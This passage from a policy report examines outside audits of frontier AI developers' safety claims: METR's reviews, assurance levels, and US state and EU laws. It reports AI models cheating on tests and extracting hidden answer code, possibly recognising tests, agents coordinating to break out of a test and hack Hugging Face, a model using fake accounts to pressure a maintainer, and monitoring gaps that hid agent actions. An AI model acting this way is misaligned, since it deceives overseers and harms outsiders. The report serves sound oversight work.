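| AAL-3, high | Every model in full, relevant internal communications, and anything else the assessor asks to examine | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Possibly early 2027 |
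| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for detecting inflated claims. An AAL-1 assessor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, the assessor also repeats a sample of the company's tests and reads the logs, which could reveal that the company published only its favourable results. The assessor would still probably miss a secret training run. Finding one requires a reliable account of all the company's computing power, which the proposal expects only at AAL-3 and above.

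The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 assessment would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 assessment $1 million or more. Those are small sums for the leading developers. Finding qualified people and getting the company's consent are harder. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits.

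Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. In economic theory, unravelling depends on the same suspicion of silence. It should work better with auditors than with customers, because an auditor knows exactly what it asked for and didn't get.

### Written assurances from OpenAI

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR evaluated whether the model, or others soon to follow, could cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a new "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading.

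METR took the same approach to a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it had shared any tools or techniques known to improve the model's performance drastically;
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results;
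- it did not rely on the model for critical safety work inside the company.

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. They mattered because its conclusion depended on an upper limit on the model's ability. METR measures ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimated Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 hours by April 2026 if past trends continued. It considered even a model with a 20-hour time horizon not capable enough to cause the catastrophes it was assessing.

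METR tested how much its own choices affected this result. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting successful cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither changed the conclusion. But if OpenAI had held back a tool that made the model far more capable, these checks would not have shown it.

Written assurances are still useful because an employee could easily know that a specific claim, such as "we shared all our best tools", is false, while a general statement that a model is safe is hard to disprove. Assurances would be more useful if developers faced a penalty for answering falsely.

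### A capability test that gave three answers

By June 2026, METR could no longer reliably measure OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reports how much its estimate depends on what counts as success.

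| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR based this conclusion, which confirmed OpenAI's position, on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

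METR found some of the misbehaviour reassuring because OpenAI had internally detected cheating and concealment and told METR about them, which suggested that it would also detect something worse. METR warned that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. A standard test before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that evades the monitors. METR thinks that telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

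### Two reviews of Anthropic's arguments

METR has also reviewed developers' arguments without running a full set of new tests. It first reviewed Anthropic's claim that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR received drafts of Anthropic's report with and without redactions.

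#### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

For its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR received the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. METR mostly agreed with the removals and found that the removed text had little influence on its conclusions. Members of the public can't make that judgement without seeing the text, so this simple check is useful.

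Anthropic's private answers to METR were more revealing. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but it then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated this ability. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated search for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks it was meant to check. Staff had checked those tasks by hand, and METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

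METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 had harmful goals. METR thought the model might have recognised that it was being tested, and it knew of minor misconduct that the tests had missed. In one set of METR's own software tasks, the model had cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals. METR (2026) would have been less confident in the low rating if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

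Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. In one of the significant objections, METR had asked Anthropic to say more clearly, preferably in a testable form, what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. The revisions improved the report's argument but did not add safeguards. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what the original lacked.

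#### A survey of 16 employees

In a separate report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of this ability, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

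The lowest answer available in Anthropic's employee survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that such answers can't support a claim that the risk is very low. The survey also told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule the dangerous level of ability in or out, and introduced the key question by asking about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

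Five of the 16 participants did not answer "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said so. METR (2026) considered it a significant problem that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no", and expected Anthropic to correct it.

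The miscount is a small error, and METR found it only because Anthropic shared details of the follow-up. The bigger problem is that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't support the low rating. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because, even after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

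Readers who learn only that METR agreed would therefore get the wrong impression of Anthropic's evidence. Experience from public use also isn't available before a release, or for a model the company doesn't release. An assessor should say separately whether it agrees with a conclusion and whether the developer's evidence supports it, as METR did.

### Assessments inside the companies

#### Four developers at once

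In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. The assessment also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

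None of the four companies had published a finding of this kind about the whole industry, and a study of released models could not have produced it. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that any company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and that METR would not have revealed that it had taken part. A company with embarrassing results could therefore have withdrawn and looked the same as one that METR had never approached. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer can't use the results to choose the safest.

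#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned for two, but invited them back twice when they raised questions about missing data. For the last visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts of agents' work, up from about 285. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR, the investigators learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to two days, the published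 account would have missed much of what happened.

OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards and its plans for fixing them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation had arguably not covered the most important parts. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. Shortly before the first visit, METR had called for investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

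For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators had six days to examine over a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all in that time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. Sol made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and it often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning uncritically. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Assessors will probably need AI to handle records on this scale, but at least some of the analysis should come from a model made by a different company.

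OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day, which included plans to strengthen its security. The report drew partly on METR's findings, but METR did not see it before publication or check its claims.

#### A three-week look at OpenAI's monitoring

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. Both worked on OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site.

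METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from it. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These findings are more useful than another opinion about whether a risk is low, because someone can check whether each weakness is still there. A short return visit would have let the evaluators verify OpenAI's statement.

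This exercise had some of the access that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, but not the duration. The evaluations of Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol are closer to AAL-1, because METR had to accept so much without verifying it.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also examine some models before release, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. They don't depend on developers for funding, but under a voluntary agreement they still need the developer's permission to test a model.

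In July 2026, a test by the UK institute produced a finding unwelcome to a developer. Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but said more often that they thought they were in a test. Anthropic agreed that the behaviour was serious, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own published assessment. The incident shows that a test can endanger outsiders, so a government that requires such tests should set rules for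 containment.

### Who controls what the public learns

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, has set minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR meets one obvious test of independence by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, but *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it does accept free use of models. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of free model credits, which is within the estimated price of an entire AAL-1 assessment. The credits paid for the analysis and were not income, but METR could not easily have done the work without them.

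Developers kept varying degrees of control over what METR could publish.

| Assessment in 2026 | The developer's power over publication | What METR reported about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on automated research | Could redact the review or veto it entirely | No redactions |
| Four-company assessment | Could redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently, but could not veto the public report | Some interesting supporting details removed; any important redactions noted |
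| GPT-5.6 Sol | Had to approve the text, and could legally block conclusions based on private information | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Hugging Face investigation | Could redact private information other than the basic terms of the work | Some redactions; edits to structure, emphasis and tone after feedback |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | Could redact the public summary, and METR could not independently disclose the redactions | Full 61-page report to OpenAI, only a broad summary for the public |

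OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that the review of the GPT-5.6 Sol text was only about confidential information, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer that never uses its veto may still influence the result, because the assessor knows the veto exists.

METR is unusually open about this influence. It says that its dependence on good relationships with developers affected the design of the four-company assessment and its decisions about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant to its main findings. During the Hugging Face investigation, its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. METR stands by its conclusions in both the assessment and the investigation.

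The concern about discouraging companies is reasonable, but it shows that an assessor that depends on companies for access can face pressure even if it takes no fee. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, whereas central payment, as in Gujarat, would not.

A developer can also currently choose not to request a review. The trust that helps govern Anthropic had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

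Brundage and colleagues recommend several other protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop for a more lenient contract. People who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on the other side. A separate body would inspect the auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the company under audit would have to pay for the audit.

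### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety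 researchers* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company.

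The accounts agree that the dispute involved the handling of information, but they disagree on whether the researchers did anything wrong. The Wall Street Journal's sources said OpenAI accused the researchers of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the misconduct went further. The company did not say publicly what else it accused them of, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified.

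The dismissals could weaken future assessments even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know why a colleague was fired will probably say as little as possible to an assessor, who may then miss problems that were never written down. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also help the company, since AI developers worry that outside evaluators could pass their secrets to rivals. A good rule would list what staff may share with an assessor and protect anyone who keeps to the list.

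### Few assessors and fast-changing models

METR carried out or took part in every non-government assessment described in this section. It appears to be good at the work and candid about its limits, but relying so heavily on one organisation is risky. If METR has a blind spot, every developer's assessment may share it. A regulator would also struggle to commission a meaningful second opinion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large audits could draw on several specialist organisations under one lead auditor. This would let smaller groups gain experience.

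Even a good assessment can be out of date by the time it is published. METR began its official review of Anthropic's automated research argument on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the argument nor the review covered. Researchers assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while the company was already expanding it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which can make even an up-to-date assessment too favourable.

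Faster reviews would help, but they would leave less time to find problems like the missing survey answer. About once a year, assessors could instead examine in depth what changes slowly, such as how a company makes release decisions. They could then check each new model for changes that would undermine those findings. For the Opus 4.6 argument, that would mean asking Anthropic's staff again, with a better set of answer choices, whether the new model could replace an entry-level researcher.

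## What current laws require and can enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave METR internal access. California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require developers to publish some of what METR examined, and Illinois will also require an annual audit. The three laws share much of their wording, so it is fairly easy to see what each extra duty adds.

### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow the same pattern. The Illinois General Assembly followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial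 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its duties take effect in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
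| Broad power for officials to add rules | No | Yes | None stated |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Under all three laws, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the developer uses and how it manages the risks of models it runs internally. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so outsiders will at least see when a company weakens a promise.

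The developer still decides what to promise. A framework that says the company "may consider" a pause covers a required topic but is almost impossible to break. New York's wording is slightly stricter, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires only a description of how they "approach" it.

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, this contains basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third parties took part, and any other steps they took under their framework.

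These summaries can contain very little detail. A large developer could probably comply by writing, "We assessed biological risk with ProtocolQA. The model scored below human experts. No third party took part." A reader would not learn which version of the test or the model the developer used, how many runs it made, or what other tests it tried. The laws don't require these details or any capability scores. Illinois requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about models. That will make reports easier to collect and compare, but developers can still leave numbers out.

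New York could require more detailed reports without a new law. Its Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act and consider further publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency lacks such broad power. New York's regulators could, for example, require developers to report the number of runs, the model version and a list of every test of a dangerous ability. Since the same few companies operate in all three states, a New York rule would probably improve the reports available to everyone.

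Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state, while in New York the state office must agree to the change. California's SB 53 requires officials to review reports of serious incidents but not these summaries, so an inflated claim about internal use could go unquestioned.

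Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 doesn't give anyone a specific right to read that text, so California's attorney general would presumably have to demand it during an investigation. Neither the Californian nor the New York law provides for a check like METR's review of the five passages that Anthropic removed from its sabotage report.

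### When a false statement breaks the law

All three laws ban developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

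| Claim or omission | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| "Our model solves 80% of a coding benchmark" | No, because it isn't about catastrophic risk |
| "The risk that our model helps someone make a biological weapon is low" | Yes, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable |
| "We gave the model a tier in every risk category, as our framework requires" | Yes for a large developer, with the same exception |
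| No mention of a failed safety test | Only if the silence makes something the developer did publish misleading |

The exception matters most for low-risk ratings. An attorney general who thinks a rating is wrong would face the defence that the company honestly believed it and had some evidence for it. The laws don't specify who must prove good faith. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature added the exception to SB 53 in its final amendments, which also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million.

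An outside assessment can weaken this defence. If METR tells a developer that its employee survey can't support a low rating, and the developer repeats the rating without better evidence, the developer will struggle to argue that the statement was reasonable. Independent assessment makes the false-statement rule easier to enforce, even if the assessor has no legal powers, but it also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to advise against requesting an assessment.

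A large developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a separate violation, which the good-faith exception does not cover. This makes the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers more promising than a complaint about a rating. The dispute may depend on which of OpenAI's two documents counts as its framework, and whether that framework included the promise to assign tiers.

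California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The suit suggests that the state is willing to take on a leading developer, but because it concerns a different matter, it offers little evidence of how courts would treat a misleading risk report.

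### Capability claims and advertising law

Inflated capability claims mostly fall under ordinary consumer law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. It expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, whereas under the state AI laws an attorney general has to show that a statement was false or misleading.

In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool to classify academic writing but marketed it for a much wider range of material.

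Workado settled and paid no fine, but it had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, keep the evidence for any future claims, and notify customers about the settlement.

Stopping the company took a precise claim in its advertisement, an independent test showing that the claim was wrong, and enforcement by the FTC. The same approach could work against a false benchmark score. It would be much harder to use against a claim that a model "does the work of a professional software engineer", because the developer and the FTC could disagree about what that means. A best-of-ten score falls between these two cases. The score is true, but the FTC could argue that an ordinary reader would mistake it for the model's usual performance.

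### Employees and incident reports

Some false statements will come to light only if an employee reports them. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. This protection covers reports of false risk statements, which violate the Act. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

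But the law protects employees only when they report concerns to certain people. In California, these are the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. Neither state includes outside assessors or auditors. An OpenAI employee who told the attorney general about a misleading risk report would be covered, but one who told METR would have to find protection in other laws. Adding auditors to the lists would be a small change that would help audits considerably.

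Incident reports could also expose false reassurance, much as road tests exposed Volkswagen. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. However, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An event like the Hugging Face attack could easily fall outside both definitions, even though someone reading a low-risk rating would want to know about it.

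### Whether the Illinois audit covers the truth of risk claims

From 2028, every large developer in Illinois must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement as the main way the Act goes beyond the California and New York laws. A compliance audit can leave inflated claims unchallenged, but the Act's wording suggests that this one should do more than check compliance.

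The audit must cover compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section requires companies to publish a framework, follow it, and issue transparency reports. Subsection (f) also bans false and misleading statements about risk. An auditor who reports substantial compliance with Section 10 is therefore also reporting substantial compliance with that ban, which seems hard to do without asking whether the company's risk statements are true.

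The rest of the Act supports this reading. The drafters put the duty to report incidents (Section 15) and the whistleblower rules (Section 20) outside the audit, and they could have done the same with the ban. Section 17 lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime includes independent audits of the developers' assessment of catastrophic risks.

In practice, auditors could take a much narrower view and still claim to have followed the Act. Suppose a company states publicly that its model adds little to the risk of biological misuse. One auditor might check that the company ran an assessment, that a senior manager approved it, and that the published summary matches the internal report. The auditor could conclude that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and therefore lawful, without finding out whether it was true. Another auditor might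 read the test logs, repeat a sample of the tests and ask whether a skilled attacker would get better results.

The Act lets the auditor see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, and the audit could reach AAL-2 or fall short of it depending on how generously the company interprets that phrase. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or the right to run a model without safeguards. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

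The Act also does not expressly provide for the state to write audit standards. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these come mostly from fields such as finance, where an auditor can compare the accounts with bank records. The first few audit firms will therefore strongly influence what the law means. Even a short, nonbinding statement from the attorney general that audits must test the accuracy of risk statements would help.

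### Who chooses the auditor and who sees the report

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

These rules ban the crudest kind of bribery, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the company, which is the same incentive that spoiled audits in Gujarat. Illinois has adopted none of the main Gujarat reforms (random assignment, central payment and back-checks). The Act's fines apply only to developers, so it does not fine an auditor that signs a careless report.

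In the report, the auditor must describe material deviations from the law and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The auditor must also describe its methods and the information it reviewed. This last requirement is the best protection against a superficial audit, because readers can see whether the auditor examined test logs or only company policies.

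The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives a redacted copy. Officials can request access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions. The Act nevertheless exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

A company can't lawfully redact a finding simply because it is embarrassing. But the Act doesn't let the auditor publish a disagreement about redactions or send the full report to the state. It would be better if the auditor delivered its report to the attorney general directly and stated in the public version whether the redactions changed its meaning, as METR has done in several reviews.

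### What the fines can deter

The fines in Illinois are too small to deter much if a developer weighs the gain from an inflated claim against the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

| Chance that the state detects and proves a violation | Largest gain that a $1 million fine deters | Largest gain that a $3 million fine deters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
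| 100% | $1 million | $3 million |

If a misleading safety claim had added 0.01% to the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its listing, it would have brought in about $8 million. The claim would still have been profitable even if a $3 million fine had been certain. For any company large enough to face these fines, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

The fine for skipping an audit is also too low. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 assessment costs $1 million or more, so a company could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the maximum fine. The fine for each later audit it skips would be higher, at up to $3 million.

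A company that repeats a false statement might face a larger penalty, because the Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court treated 20 publications of a claim as 20 violations, the maximum would be $58 million ($1 million plus 19 × $3 million). It might just as easily treat them as one violation.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Customers and rivals can complain, but they can't bring a case under the Act. All three laws ban smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but impose the civil penalty only on large developers.

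The companies have other reasons to obey. A proven violation would bring bad publicity, and a listed company that misleads investors can face a shareholder lawsuit for far more than $3 million. The state laws may be most valuable for producing precise statements and audit findings that others can use. A maximum fine based on revenue would be a much better direct deterrent.

### California's rules for auditors

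In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates a voluntary status for auditors, called an independent verification organization. To qualify, an auditor must satisfy a state agency that it has the technical expertise to assess AI risks and can manage conflicts of interest. The agency must set up procedures for suspending or removing organizations for reasons including material misrepresentations in their audit reports. An organization may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

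The law gives developers one incentive to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This could encourage real checking, but a developer that mainly wants legal protection will look for the cheapest audit a court might accept. Courts should therefore ask what the auditor examined before giving the audit any weight.

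The other law, AB 1405, sets up a register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A legal guide on Mondaq lists the main conditions. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their records for at least ten years. Each report must state its limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

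These are good professional rules, but Gujarat's auditors also had to hold qualifications and could lose their licences. Neither Californian law changes who chooses the auditor. The definition of a covered audit also focuses on internal controls, so an auditor could meet every requirement without testing any claims about a model.

#### The executive order and what followed

Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The state must publish its criteria for independent verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The December deadline is only a month before the Illinois audit duty begins, but the register work should help companies there judge which auditors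 are competent.

The order also told officials to consult experts on stronger laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the questions, including whether to place auditors inside frontier laboratories and whether to require independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Independent verification would address inflated safety claims more directly than anything in SB 53. Neither proposal is law yet. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that an emergency shutdown mechanism, another idea in the order, is not yet law either.

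The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. They call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). CalMatters reports that the state would also license auditors and consider assigning them to evaluations itself. If the state assigned auditors, that would be the first real step towards the Gujarat design in an American AI law.

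### Europe's duty and the White House Accord

The European Union's rules fall between a voluntary review and a compulsory audit. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

Developers who sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment. It is also exempt if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find qualified evaluators, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

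The first exception could be circular, because the developer has to judge how safe the model is before outsiders have tested it. The second is more sensible because it keeps the duty in place while there are few evaluators and treats the missing evaluation as a reason for caution. A developer could still abuse it by offering so little money or access that no suitable evaluator applies.

Under the Code, the detailed reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary. The Commission has stronger powers than the American states. It can demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose these fines on a company that gives misleading information in response to a request. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5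 billion, or 500 times the largest single fine in Illinois.

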